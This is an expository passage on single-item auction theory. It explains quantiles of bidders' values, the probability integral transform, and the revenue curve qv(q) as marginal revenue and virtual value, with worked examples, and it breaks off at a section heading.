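# The quantile representation of bidders' values and the revenue curve qv(q) in single-item auctions

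## Selling one item to bidders with private values

Auction theory is the part of economics that studies how to sell when the seller does not know what the buyers would pay. Its best-known question is which way of selling a single item brings in the most money on average. The quantile representation makes this question easier by replacing the amount a bidder would pay with the bidder's rank, the probability that a fresh draw from the same distribution would be higher. The distribution then enters the analysis only through a curve that gives the seller's expected revenue at each probability of sale. Choosing an auction then closely resembles a problem from introductory economics, the monopolist's choice of how much to sell.

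### The model

A seller has one indivisible item and faces n bidders. Bidder i has a value vᵢ, the most that bidder would pay for the item, which only bidder i knows. The values are drawn independently, with vᵢ drawn from a distribution with cumulative distribution function Fᵢ and density fᵢ, where Fᵢ(v) is the probability that vᵢ is at most v. When the bidders are alike, they share a single F. The distributions are common knowledge among the seller and bidders. The item is worth nothing to the seller, who therefore cares only about revenue.

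Everyone is also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. A bidder with value v gains v − p if they win and pay p, and zero if they lose and pay nothing.

Private values are a strong assumption, because they require that learning what rivals know would not change what the item is worth to a bidder. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) illustrates this with a painting. Rivals may not know how much a bidder enjoys looking at it, or they may not know whether it is an old master or a copy, while the bidder has inside information about this. Only the uncertainty about taste fits the private-value model. A bidder who learns a rival's taste might bid differently, but the painting is worth as much to that bidder as before. Wholesalers who all plan to resell in the same market fit the model badly, since each would want to know what the others think the goods will fetch.

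The running example has two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], so F(v) = v. On average the higher of the two values is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3.

### Posting a price

The simplest way to sell is to post a price p that a bidder can accept or reject. A single bidder accepts with probability 1 − F(p), so the expected revenue is p(1 − F(p)). If the bidder's value is uniform on [0, 1], this is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2 with revenue 1/4. With two such bidders whose values are independent, the item goes unsold only if both values are below p, so the expected revenue is p(1 − p²), which peaks at p ≈ 0.577 with revenue of about 0.385.

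### Second-price and first-price auctions

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the rivals do. To see why, consider a bidder with value v, and let c be the highest rival bid. Any bid above c buys the item at price c, and any bid below c wins nothing and pays nothing. The bidder's own bid therefore affects whether they buy the item but not the price. The bidder wants to buy at price c when c is below v and doesn't want to when c is above v, and bidding v achieves the preferred outcome for every possible c.

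Vickrey proposed this format in 1961, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, as the sealed-bid counterpart of the ascending auction, in which bidding stops at roughly the second-highest value because only one interested bidder is left. He liked that it saves bidders effort, since each needs only to appraise the item and can ignore the others. He also saw that a dishonest seller could add a late bid just under the top one, and he suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids.

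Although bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, other equilibria exist. In the running example, Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, points out that if one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, neither can gain by changing their bid alone, and the seller earns nothing. But this equilibrium breaks down once the bidder who is meant to bid 0 bids their true value, and that bidder loses nothing by doing so. Auction theorists usually set such equilibria aside for this reason, which seems reasonable.

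In a first-price auction the highest bid also wins, but the winner pays that bid. Bidding one's full value yields a gain of zero, so bidders shade their bids below their values by an amount that depends on what their rivals do. Suppose in the running example that the rival always bids half of the rival's own value. A bid of b (up to 1/2) then wins with probability 2b, and the bidder's expected gain is (v − b)·2b, which is largest at b = v/2. If both bid half their values, neither gains by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium. Vickrey found that with N uniform bidders the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value, so bidders shade less when there are more of them.

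The first-price prediction assumes that bidders correctly guess how others behave, which the dominant-strategy prediction does not require. Hartline (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Approximation*, describes a classroom test in which 21 students received values uniform on [0,4] and bid for real dollars in two-person first-price auctions. They tended to bid above the predicted half of their value, as subjects in laboratory auctions generally do. One class is weak evidence, and a few of the students already knew the theory, but such overbidding could lead anyone who infers values from first-price bids by assuming equilibrium to overestimate them.

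If bidders follow the equilibrium, the seller earns the same on average from either auction. The second-price auction yields the average of the lower value, 1/3, and the first-price auction yields half the average of the higher value, also 1/3. This is an instance of revenue equivalence, a general result about auctions that allocate the item in the same way. But Vickrey calculated that, with two uniform bidders, the variance of the price is four times as large in the second-price auction. A risk-neutral seller would ignore this difference, but a risk-averse one might not.

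Both auctions bring in less revenue than posting a price of 0.577, because with two bidders and no minimum price, the item sells for almost nothing when one bidder has a low value.

### The reserve price

The remedy is a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. In a second-price auction with reserve r, the winner pays the larger of r and the second-highest bid. If nobody bids at least r, the seller keeps the item.

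In the running example the effect of r takes a few lines to work out. If both values lie below r, which happens with probability r², the seller loses a sale that would have brought in r/3 on average. If exactly one value lies below r, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r), the winner pays r instead of the lower value, and the seller gains r/2 on average. The net change is

r²(1 − r) − r³/3 = r² − (4/3)r³.

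For small r the gain is of order r² and the loss only of order r³, so a small reserve always raises revenue. Riley and Samuelson, in *Optimal Auctions*, made this argument for general distributions and showed that the best reserve is strictly above the seller's own value for the item. Here the net change is largest at r = 1/2, where revenue rises by a quarter, from 1/3 to 5/12, even though the seller sometimes refuses to sell to a bidder who is willing to pay.

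A reserve also works in a first-price auction, where it raises the bids even of bidders whose values are well above it. Riley and Samuelson computed that with r = 1/2, a bidder with value v ≥ 1/2 bids v/2 + 1/(8v). A bidder with value 1 therefore bids 0.625, compared with 0.5 without a reserve. Expected revenue is again 5/12.

The best reserve in the running example is 1/2 for any number of uniform bidders, the same as the best posted price for a single bidder. In a second-price auction with reserve r, each bidder in effect faces a posted price equal to the larger of r and m, where m is the highest value among the others. When m is above 1/2, a reserve of 1/2 has no effect. When m is below 1/2, the seller is in effect selling to one bidder, and 1/2 is the best price. The argument works for any number of similar bidders, provided the revenue from a posted price rises to a single peak and then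 falls. The reserve matters less as the number of bidders n grows. With a reserve of 1/2, the probability that the item goes unsold is (1/2)ⁿ, which is a quarter for two bidders and about one in a thousand for ten.

A reserve also requires the seller to stick to it. If no one bids, the seller is tempted to lower the reserve and try again. Riley and Samuelson noted that bidders who expect a second round will bid differently in the first, which leaves the seller worse off.

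### Incentive compatibility and the payment formula

Besides using posted prices and the two auctions, a seller could charge entry fees, make the losers pay as well, run several rounds, or hold a lottery. There are too many such procedures to compare one by one. By the revelation principle, however, the seller loses nothing by considering only procedures in which bidders report their values and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Economists call these procedures incentive compatible. For any selling procedure and any equilibrium of it, the seller can build a new procedure in which bidders report their values, and the seller works out what each would have done in the old procedure and carries out the result. If a bidder could gain by lying in the new procedure, that bidder could also have gained by acting differently in the old one, which contradicts the equilibrium.

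For one bidder, let x(v) be the probability of winning with value v and p(v) the expected payment, both averaged over the other bidders' possible values. The average p(v) includes cases where the bidder loses and pays nothing. A bidder with value v who acts as if the value were z has an expected payoff of v·x(z) − p(z). Acting on the true value is optimal when no z gives a higher payoff than z = v.

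Take two values, a low one a and a high one b. The high bidder must not prefer to imitate the low one, and the low bidder must not prefer to imitate the high one:

b·x(b) − p(b) ≥ b·x(a) − p(a)

a·x(a) − p(a) ≥ a·x(b) − p(b)

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves (b − a)(x(b) − x(a)) ≥ 0, so a bidder's chance of winning must not fall as their value rises. No payment rule can avoid this, because a bidder with a higher value is always willing to pay at least as much for extra probability of winning as a bidder with a lower one.

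Once the chances of winning are fixed, the payments follow. If a bidder with value zero pays nothing,

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫x(z)dz, with z running from 0 to v.

The reason is again that bidders can imitate one another. A bidder with a slightly higher value, v + dv, can copy a bidder with value v, winning as often and paying as much but valuing the item dv more each time. This adds x(v)·dv to the expected gain, so the expected gain from honest bidding must rise by at least that much. The bidder with value v can likewise copy the one just above, which stops the gain from rising any faster. A bidder's expected gain therefore grows at the rate x(v), and its total is the integral of x from 0 to v. The payment is the bidder's expected value, v·x(v), minus that gain. Myerson also proved the converse, that if the chance of winning never falls as the value rises and payments follow this formula, honest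 bidding is an equilibrium.

In the running example without a reserve, the higher value wins, so x(v) = v and the formula gives p(v) = v² − v²/2 = v²/2. The expected payment is the same in a first-price auction, where a bidder wins with probability v and pays v/2 on winning. A bidder with value 0.8 who behaves honestly wins with probability 0.8, pays 0.32 on average and gains 0.32. Acting like a 0.7 bidder saves 0.075 in expected payment but reduces the expected value from the item by 0.08, so the gain drops to 0.315. Acting like a 0.9 bidder also gives 0.315.

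For a posted price of 1/2, x(v) jumps from 0 to 1 at v = 1/2, so the formula gives a payment of 1/2 for every buyer, which matches the posted price.

### The seller's problem

The integral in the payment formula makes revenue hard to maximise. It covers the chances of winning at all values below v, so raising the chance of winning at a low value reduces what the seller can collect at every higher value. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a single bidder whose value is uniformly distributed. The best price is 0.2 if the value is 0.2 and 0.7 if the value is 0.7, so no single price is best in both cases. The seller can't ask the bidder for the value, because a bidder who knew that the answer set the price would always report a low one. In Myerson's extreme case, a seller who commits to selling to the lone bidder whenever the value is positive would receive only reports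 of tiny values and earn nothing.

A seller who only wants the item to go to the bidder who values it most can run a second-price auction, which achieves this for every set of values and requires no knowledge of F. No auction maximizes revenue for every set of values, so the seller must accept less revenue at some values to earn more at others, using F to weight them. The seller chooses the bidders' chances of winning to maximize the sum of their expected payments, provided that no bidder's chance falls as their value rises and that only one item is sold.

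### From Vickrey to Bulow and Roberts

Vickrey compared particular auctions, mostly for uniform values. Lucking Reiley notes that economists generally credit him with inventing the second-price sealed-bid auction. Twenty years later, Myerson asked which of all possible procedures is best, and he allowed bidders' values to come from different distributions. He answered the question completely for independent values, but economists found his answer hard to follow. In the same year, Riley and Samuelson published a simpler treatment, which covered a narrower family of auctions and bidders whose values come from the same distribution.

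Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, tried to make the theory readable to anyone who had taken a course in price theory. They argued that Myerson's problem is virtually identical to that of a monopolist who sells in several separate markets and can charge a different price in each, with bidders in place of markets. They acknowledged that they were mainly reinterpreting existing results in familiar terms, although they also extended earlier work somewhat. For each bidder, they plotted each possible value on the price axis and the probability that the bidder's value exceeds it on the quantity axis, which made the distribution look like a demand curve.

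## The quantile of a value and why it is uniform

The rank that Bulow and Roberts put on the horizontal axis is called the bidder's quantile. For a bidder with value v it is

q = 1 − F(v),

so a low quantile means a strong bidder, with q = 0 at the top of the distribution and q = 1 at the bottom. Solving for v takes a quantile back to a value:

v(q) = F⁻¹(1 − q),

where F⁻¹, the inverse of F, takes a probability and returns the value at which F reaches it. Goldner (2022), in *Single-Parameter Optimal Revenue (continued)*, gives the example of values uniform between $0 and $10. There the quantile 0.1 corresponds to $9, because one bidder in ten would have a value above $9. In the running example F(v) = v, so v(q) = 1 − q. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, F(v) = 1 − e^(−v), so q = e^(−v) and v(q) = −ln q.

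Many authors instead count from the bottom, using t = F(v) = 1 − q. The Brown University lecture notes *Sampling from a Probability Distribution* (2025) describe this as the more usual definition but use 1 − F(v) for pricing, because a posted price of v(q) then sells with probability q. Some authors, including Myerson, use the letter q for F(v), so the difference is easy to miss.

### Why the quantile is uniform

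Suppose that F is continuous, so that no single value has positive probability, and pick any number a between 0 and 1. A bidder's quantile is at most a exactly when the bidder's value is at least v(a). By the definition of v(a), the probability of a value that high is a. In symbols,

P(q ≤ a) = P(v ≥ v(a)) = 1 − F(v(a)) = a.

The quantile is at most a with probability a for every a in [0,1], so it is uniform on [0,1] regardless of F. For example, if values are exponential with rate 1, the quantile is at most 0.3 when the value is at least −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.204, which happens with probability e^(−1.204) ≈ 0.3.

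The argument still holds when the distribution has gaps. If values between 3 and 4 never occur, F is flat there and several values may solve F(v) = 1 − a. Defining v(a) as the smallest of them works because values in the gap have probability zero.

Statisticians call this result the probability integral transform. It means that a tenth of bidders are in the top tenth, and it does not describe how bidders behave. It requires ranking each value with the distribution that the value came from. Suppose that the true distribution function is v² on [0,1], but the seller believes it is v and so computes quantiles as 1 − v. Then 19% of bidders seem to be in the top tenth, because the probability of a value above 0.9 is 1 − 0.81. Covington and Miller (2026), in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces*, prove in a very general setting that only the correct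 distribution gives uniform output. This is why statisticians can use the transform to test a model against data.

### Point masses

The proof fails if many bidders share the same value, which can easily happen. Suppose in the running example that a shop sells the same item for 1/2. A bidder who would otherwise have paid up to 0.8 will now pay at most 1/2 in the auction. Half of all bidders then have a value of exactly 1/2, and the others have values spread evenly below it, so F(v) equals v below 1/2 and jumps to 1 at 1/2.

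Every bidder with value 1/2 now has 1 − F(v) = 0, so 1 − F(v) is zero half the time and otherwise lies between 1/2 and 1, which means it isn't uniform. Brown University's notes state the uniformity result for an arbitrary distribution, but their proof uses the step F(F⁻¹(y)) = y, which is false at a jump. Here F⁻¹(0.7) is 1/2, but F(1/2) is 1. The proof in the University of Bath's *The Probability Integral Transform* handles jumps correctly. Without continuity, the probability that F(v) is at most u can be below u but never above it, so low values of 1 − F(v) come up more often than they would under a uniform distribution.

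One repair is to reverse the order of the two steps. Draw q uniformly from [0,1] first, and then set the bidder's value to v(q), defined as the smallest value at which F reaches 1 − q. In the example,

v(q) = 1/2 for q up to 1/2, and v(q) = 1 − q for larger q.

Half of the draws give a value of 1/2 and the rest spread evenly below it, as they should. In general, v(q) is at most x exactly when 1 − q is at most F(x), which has probability F(x) because 1 − q is uniform. This holds even if F is not continuous. *Coarse Price Discrimination* (2026) uses this representation from the start, treating each buyer's value as a function of a uniform draw and averaging over the draws.

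The other repair starts from the value and breaks ties at random. Let V be a uniform random number that is independent of the value, and set

q = 1 − F(v) + V·P(v),

where P(v) is the probability of drawing exactly the value v. A bidder with value 1/2 then gets the quantile V/2, which is uniform between 0 and 1/2. For the other bidders P(v) is zero and nothing changes. The overall result is uniform on [0,1]. Covington and Miller trace the device to Ferguson in 1967. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that nothing is lost, since applying v(q) to the randomised quantile returns the original value with probability 1.

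In an auction, this settles ties fairly. If two bidders both have value 1/2, their quantiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2, so each is the lower one half the time. Giving the item to the bidder with the lower quantile is then the same as tossing a coin. *Simultaneous Auctions are Approximately Revenue-Optimal for Subadditive Bidders* (2023) describes the same trick differently, giving each bidder a value and a uniform tie-breaking number that decides between equal values but does not enter the payments.

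Point masses also affect posted prices. At a price of 1/2, the bidder in the example buys with probability 1/2, and at any higher price the bidder never buys. A seller who wants to sell with probability 0.3 must post 1/2 and sell to a willing buyer only 60% of the time. With quantiles, the seller serves the bidder whenever q is at most 0.3. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) rank buyers by quantile in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, a study of markets with many buyers and sellers, and their main inequality covers distributions with point masses without a separate argument.

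The quantile can also represent randomness in how people bid. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the item. Suppose two bidders both value the item at exactly 1. Neither can settle on one predictable bid, because the rival would bid just above it or, if it were too high to be worth beating, bid nothing. In equilibrium, each picks a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A bid of b then wins with probability b and costs b, so every bid in this range gives an expected profit of zero. Equivalently, each bidder has a uniform quantile q and bids 1 − q, with no further randomness.

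Ding (2026), in *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, proves that every equilibrium of the two-bidder game has a description of this kind, provided that values are independent and neither bidder has a point mass at zero. Ding uses this description to derive an explicit formula for the equilibrium bids. The formula covers smooth distributions and finite lists of values, which earlier work had treated separately, and any mixture of the two.

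### One scale for different bidders

Researchers often describe this kind of work as taking place in quantile space. Every bidder's quantile has the same distribution, so it serves as a common scale for bidders whose values may have nothing else in common. Take three bidders with different distributions:

| Distribution of values | v(q) | Value at q = 0.1 | Value at q = 0.5 | Value at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
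| Uniform on [0,1] | 1 − q | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Uniform on [0,2] | 2(1 − q) | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | −ln q | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

All three bidders have uniform quantiles and differ only in v(q). The exponential bidder's value is lower than the second bidder's at middle quantiles and higher near q = 0, where −ln q grows without limit.

A bidder's quantile gives the rank of their value within their own distribution, but not its amount in money. Any transformation that preserves the order of the values leaves the quantiles unchanged. For example, if every value doubles or the seller changes currency, v(q) is rescaled but each bidder's quantile stays the same. Bidders with different distributions can therefore have equal quantiles but different values, and the bidder with the lower quantile may even have the lower value. A bidder from the first row with q = 0.2 has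 a value of 0.8, while one from the second row with q = 0.5 has a value of 1. In an example from Bulow and Roberts, bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and bidder B's is uniform between 10 and 30, so B's value is at least as high as A's whatever their quantiles.

When the bidders are alike, they share a single v(q), and the lowest quantile does belong to the highest value. The chance of winning then becomes very simple. Suppose that n alike bidders compete and the highest value wins, as in a second-price auction without a reserve. A bidder with quantile q wins if the other n − 1 bidders all have quantiles above q. Each does so with probability 1 − q, and their values are independent, so

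y(q) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

The allocation rule x(v) = F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ varies with the distribution of values, but rewriting it in terms of the quantile gives y(q) = x(v(q)) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the same for every distribution. For example, with five bidders, one exactly at the top tenth (q = 0.1) wins with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, count quantiles from the bottom, so they write the rule as tⁿ⁻¹, and they also note that it does not depend on the distribution of values.

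The formula also holds with point masses if the lower randomised quantile wins a tie. In the example with the shop and two bidders, a bidder with value 1/2 has a quantile uniform between 0 and 1/2, so the bidder wins with probability 3/4, the average of 1 − q over that range. Counting directly gives the same answer, because the rival has a lower value half the time and ties the other half, and the bidder wins half of the ties. Using F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ would wrongly give 1.

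A reserve price r makes the rule depend on the distribution F. The rule is then (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ for quantiles up to 1 − F(r) and zero beyond that. For r = 1/2, the cut-off is a quantile of 0.5 in the first row of the table, 0.75 in the second and about 0.61 in the third. A bidder's chance of winning must not fall as their value rises, which in quantile terms means that y(q) must not rise as q rises.

A bidder's quantile is uniform whether or not values are independent, but using 1 − q as the chance of beating a rival relies on independence. If two bidders always had the same value, each one's quantile would still be uniform, but the two quantiles would always be equal and 1 − q would no longer be the chance of beating the rival. The transform removes differences between the bidders' individual distributions but not dependence between their values.

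### Averages without a density

The average of some quantity g(v), such as a payment, over a bidder's possible values is normally the integral of g(v)·f(v), with the density f weighting each value by how common it is. Substituting q = 1 − F(v) gives dq = −f(v)dv, so the density disappears into the new variable and

average of g(v) = ∫ g(v(q)) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

Equal widths on the quantile scale hold equal shares of bidders. The range from quantile 0.50 to 0.51 contains 1% of any distribution, whereas the range from value 1 to 1.01 contains 0.5% of the uniform distribution on [0,2], about 0.37% of the exponential distribution and none of the uniform distribution on [0,1]. Hartline relies on this when he averages over a range of bidders, a step in ironing, the treatment of revenue curves that are not concave. On the value scale, he would have to correct for the density at each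 point.

Setting g(v) = v shows that the area under v(q) is the bidder's average value, which is 1/2, 1 and 1 for the three rows of the table. The winner's average value among n bidders with the same value distribution is n times the integral of v(q)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, because each bidder contributes equally. For two uniform bidders this is 2∫(1 − q)²dq = 2/3, the average higher value in the running example. It is 3/2 for two exponential bidders and 11/24 for two bidders with access to the shop. The usual density formula does not apply directly to the bidders with the shop, because F has no density at its jump.

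### The distribution as a demand curve

Myerson had already made this change of variables in 1981. To handle distributions whose revenue curves are not concave, he defined four functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The first two were his virtual value at F⁻¹(q) and its integral from 0 to q. He assumed a strictly positive density, so F had an ordinary inverse and no point masses. He used the quantile as a technical device, and Bulow and Roberts later gave it an economic meaning.

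Draw the distribution function in the usual way, with values along the horizontal axis and F(v) on the vertical axis. Give the picture a quarter-turn anticlockwise and slide it one unit to the right. The point (v, F(v)) ends up at (1 − F(v), v), which is (q, v(q)). The rising curve has become the falling demand curve that Bulow and Roberts plotted, with q as the quantity and v as the price. For the two bidders in their example, the curves are the straight lines

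p = 10 − 10q for A, and p = 30 − 20q for B.

A point mass in the value distribution creates a flat stretch in the demand curve, where a tiny price cut brings in a whole block of buyers. A gap in the possible values creates a vertical drop, where the seller can raise the price without losing sales.

The quantile q can be read as a quantity. Suppose a market contains many customers who each want one unit, and measure quantities so that the whole market counts as 1. Bulow and Roberts let F(v) be the number of customers with values of at most v, so 1 − F(p) customers buy at a price of p. If a single bidder whose value has the distribution F replaces the market, 1 − F(p) becomes the probability that this bidder buys, and the demand curve v(q) stays the same. The market buys a share q of the units for certain, whereas the single bidder buys a whole unit with probability q. A seller who cares only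 about average revenue is indifferent between the two, because both bring in the price times the quantity, qv(q), on average.

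## The revenue curve qv(q) and its slope

Multiplying the price on the demand curve by the quantity gives the revenue curve,

R(q) = q·v(q).

The revenue curve R(q) = qv(q) gives the expected revenue from one bidder who faces the price v(q) and so buys with probability q. On a graph of the demand curve, R(q) is the area of the rectangle with opposite corners at the origin and (q, v(q)). In the running example v(q) = 1 − q, so a bidder offered a price of 0.7 buys with probability 0.3, and R(0.3) = 0.21.

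### Reading the graph

On a graph of R against q, the price v(q) is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (q, R(q)), because that line rises q·v(q) over a width of q. The line of slope p through the origin therefore meets the curve at the quantile q that equals the probability of selling at price p. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (Alaei, Hartline and colleagues, 2015) uses this to compare bidders. If one bidder's curve lies below another's everywhere, each price line meets the lower curve further to the left, so the first bidder is less likely to accept any given price.

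The height of the curve's peak is the monopoly revenue, the most that a posted price can earn from this bidder. The peak is at the monopoly quantile q*, and the slope of the line from the origin to the peak is the monopoly price. At q = 1 the bidder always buys, so R(1) = v(1), the lowest possible value.

In the example from Bulow and Roberts, bidder B's value is uniform between 10 and 30, so B's revenue curve is R(q) = 30q − 20q². It peaks at q = 3/4, where the price is 15 and the revenue is 11.25, and falls to 10 at q = 1. The line through the origin with slope 20 meets the curve at q = 1/2, because B's value is above 20 with probability 1/2. Bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 10, so A's curve is 10q − 10q², which peaks at 2.5 and falls to zero at q = 1.

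### The slope

The product rule gives

R′(q) = v(q) + q·v′(q).

To find v′(q), start from the definition of v(q), which is F(v(q)) = 1 − q, and differentiate both sides with respect to q:

f(v(q))·v′(q) = −1, so v′(q) = −1/f(v(q)).

Substituting this, and writing v for v(q) and 1 − F(v) for q, gives

R′(q) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The slope is the marginal revenue, the extra revenue per unit of extra sale probability. To raise the sale probability from q to q + dq, the seller must cut the price by dq/f(v), because a small price cut dp raises the sale probability by f(v)·dp. The extra sales bring in v·dq. But a bidder who would have paid the old price, which happens with probability q = 1 − F(v), now pays dq/f(v) less, and this reduces revenue by (1 − F(v))/f(v) per unit of dq. The slope is therefore v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

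In the running example, cutting the price from 0.70 to 0.69 raises the sale probability from 0.30 to 0.31. The extra sales bring in 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069 and the lower price costs 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0030, so revenue rises by 0.0039. The slope at v = 0.7 is 2v − 1 = 0.4, which predicts a rise of 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0040. Cutting the price from 0.30 to 0.29 brings in 0.0029 and costs 0.0070, so selling more lowers revenue by 0.0041.

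Myerson had derived the same expression differently and called it the virtual value. Bulow and Roberts pointed out that it is marginal revenue. It never exceeds the bidder's value, because (1 − F(v))/f(v) cannot be negative. Hartline notes that marginal revenue equals value at the highest possible value, where there are no stronger bidders who would pay less if the price fell. Marginal revenue is zero at an interior peak of a smooth revenue curve, so the monopoly price there solves v = (1 − F(v))/f(v).

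### Regular distributions

A distribution F is regular if marginal revenue never falls as the value rises. High values have low quantiles, so this means that R′(q) never rises as q rises. F is therefore regular exactly when R is concave, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it.

Suppose first that F is regular, and take two quantiles a < b with midpoint m. The change in R over any stretch is the integral of R′ over it. The stretches from a to m and from m to b are equally wide, and R′ is never larger on the right, so

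R(m) − R(a) ≥ R(b) − R(m).

Rearranging gives R(m) ≥ (R(a) + R(b))/2, so the curve at the midpoint is at least as high as the line between the two points. A continuous curve that satisfies this for every pair of points is concave. Brown University's *Posted-Price Mechanisms* (2023) proves this direction in the same way.

Now suppose that R is concave and a < b. Over a short step h, a concave curve gains at least as much starting from a as starting from b:

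R(a + h) − R(a) ≥ R(b + h) − R(b).

Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives R′(a) ≥ R′(b). Since v(a) ≥ v(b), marginal revenue never falls as the value rises, so F is regular.

Many authors define regularity as concavity of R, because this definition doesn't require a density. The bidder from the earlier example who can buy the item in a shop for 1/2 has R(q) = q/2 up to q = 1/2 and q(1 − q) after that. The slope drops from 1/2 to 0 at the kink and keeps falling, so this bidder is regular despite the point mass.

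A regular distribution can have a point mass only at its highest value. Suppose that a tenth of bidders share the value p and some others have higher values. Over the quantiles of that tenth, the curve follows the line of slope p through the origin. If the curve were concave, it would lie on or below that line everywhere. But bidders at lower quantiles have values above p, so the curve is above the line there. For example, the distribution is irregular if half of all bidders value the item at 0 and the other half have values uniform on [0,1]. In that case the curve is concave up to quantile 1/2, and revenue is zero at higher quantiles, so no seller would want to choose them. A gap in the possible values also rules out regularity, because the curve falls vertically where the price jumps.

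The concavity must be in q, not in the price. With exponential values of mean 1, a price of p yields expected revenue p·e^(−p), which is convex in p for p > 2 but concave as a function of q. The literature uses similar names for the two conditions. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2019) notes that Che and Gale's "declining marginal revenues" condition, from a study of buyers with limited budgets, concerns revenue as a function of price.

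### Four revenue curves

| Distribution | F(v) | v(q) | R(q) | R′(q) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | v | 1 − q | q(1 − q) | 1 − 2q | 1/4 at q = 1/2, price 1/2 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 − e^(−v) | −ln q | −q ln q | −ln q − 1 | 1/e ≈ 0.368 at q = 1/e, price 1 |
| Equal-revenue | 1 − 1/v for v ≥ 1 | 1/q | 1 | 0 | 1 at every price from 1 up |
| Triangular, highest value 4 with probability 1/4 | 3v/(3v + 4) for v < 4 | 4 up to q = 1/4, then (4/3)(1 − q)/q | 4q up to q = 1/4, then (4/3)(1 − q) | 4, then −4/3 | 1 at q = 1/4, price 4 |

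The uniform curve is symmetric. The item sells a fifth of the time at a price of 0.8 and four fifths of the time at 0.2, and the expected revenue is 0.16 in both cases. The exponential curve peaks left of the middle. Its slope, the marginal revenue, is v − 1, which is infinite at the origin because values have no upper limit.

The equal-revenue curve is flat. A price of 100 sells with probability 1/100 and earns 1 on average, the same as a price of 1. Marginal revenue is zero at every value, so the distribution is barely regular. The monopoly price is not well defined. When an argument needs one, Hartline tilts the curve to 1 − ε(1 − q) for a small ε, which makes 1 the unique monopoly price.

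Triangular distributions are less familiar. Let w be the highest value and let a bidder have it with probability q*. The revenue curve climbs in a straight line from (0,0) to the peak at (q*, wq*) and descends in a straight line to (1,0). The descending side is R(q) = wq*(1 − q)/(1 − q*). To recover the distribution, find where the price line of slope p meets that side by setting pq = wq*(1 − q)/(1 − q*). Solving for q gives the sale probability at price p, and one minus that is the distribution function that Alaei and colleagues use:

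F(p) = p(1 − q*)/(p(1 − q*) + wq*) for p < w, and F(p) = 1 from w up.

With w = 4 and q* = 1/4, a price of 2 sells with probability 0.4 and earns 0.8, while a price of 4 earns 1. Jin and Li (2026) observe in *Anonymous Pricing in Large Markets* that marginal revenue is the same negative number at every value below the highest. Here it is −4/3 for a bidder with value 3.9 and for a bidder with value 0.1, so the seller wants to sell only at the highest value. Any non-negative concave curve through the same peak lies on or above the triangle, which is why triangular distributions are often the worst case in comparisons of mechanisms.

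Now hold the height of the peak at 1 and push it to the left, so that the highest value grows as its probability shrinks. *Tight Revenue Gaps among Simple Mechanisms* (2018) does this with a value of N that occurs with probability 1/N. As N grows, the distribution function tends to F(p) = p/(p + 1) and the curve to

R(q) = 1 − q.

Here v(q) = 1/q − 1, so each value is the equal-revenue value at the same quantile minus 1. A price of 9 earns 0.9 and a price of 99 earns 0.99. Revenue approaches 1 as the price rises but never reaches it, so no price maximizes revenue.

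### The ends of the curve

If the average value is finite, the revenue curve starts at zero. Every bidder with a quantile below q has a value of at least v(q), so q·v(q) is at most the area under the demand curve from 0 to q. The total area under the curve is the average value, so when that average is finite, the area from 0 to q goes to zero as q does.

The equal-revenue curve and the limit 1 − q both start at 1 instead. Both distributions have infinite means, but no price earns the seller more than 1 from either. The mean can also be much larger than the best revenue when it is finite. Hartline calculates that if all equal-revenue values above some h are lowered to h, the average value is 1 + ln h. With h = 1,000, the average is about 7.9, and the best price still earns 1.

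Regularity limits how common extreme values can be. A concave revenue curve R never rises above any of its tangents, so it stays bounded as q approaches 0. If R never exceeds some number C, a price of p sells with probability at most C/p. By contrast, under the irregular distribution with v(q) = 1/q², a price of p sells with probability 1/√p and earns √p, so a higher price always earns more. Cai and Daskalakis (2018), in *Extreme-Value Theorems for Optimal Multidimensional Pricing*, prove a similar result for the highest of several independent regular values, whose tail is eventually no fatter than that of the equal-revenue distribution. A seller therefore loses little by lowering extremely high prices to some large threshold.

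At q = 1, the curve is zero only if values can be arbitrarily close to zero. When the lowest value is well above zero, the peak may be at q = 1. For example, if values are uniform between 20 and 30, then v(q) = 30 − 10q and R′(q) = 30 − 20q. The slope is still 10 at q = 1, so the best price is 20 and every bidder buys. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) states the rule that if marginal revenue is positive at every value, the best price is the lowest value. For a uniform distribution, this happens when the lowest value is more than half the highest.

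Prices below the lowest value also always sell but earn less, so on the graph they form a vertical drop from (1, v(1)) to (1, 0). Bulow and Roberts therefore assign a marginal revenue of minus infinity to values below the bottom of the distribution. Hartline gets the same effect by setting R(1) = 0 and treating the drop as part of the slope.

### From a concave curve back to a distribution

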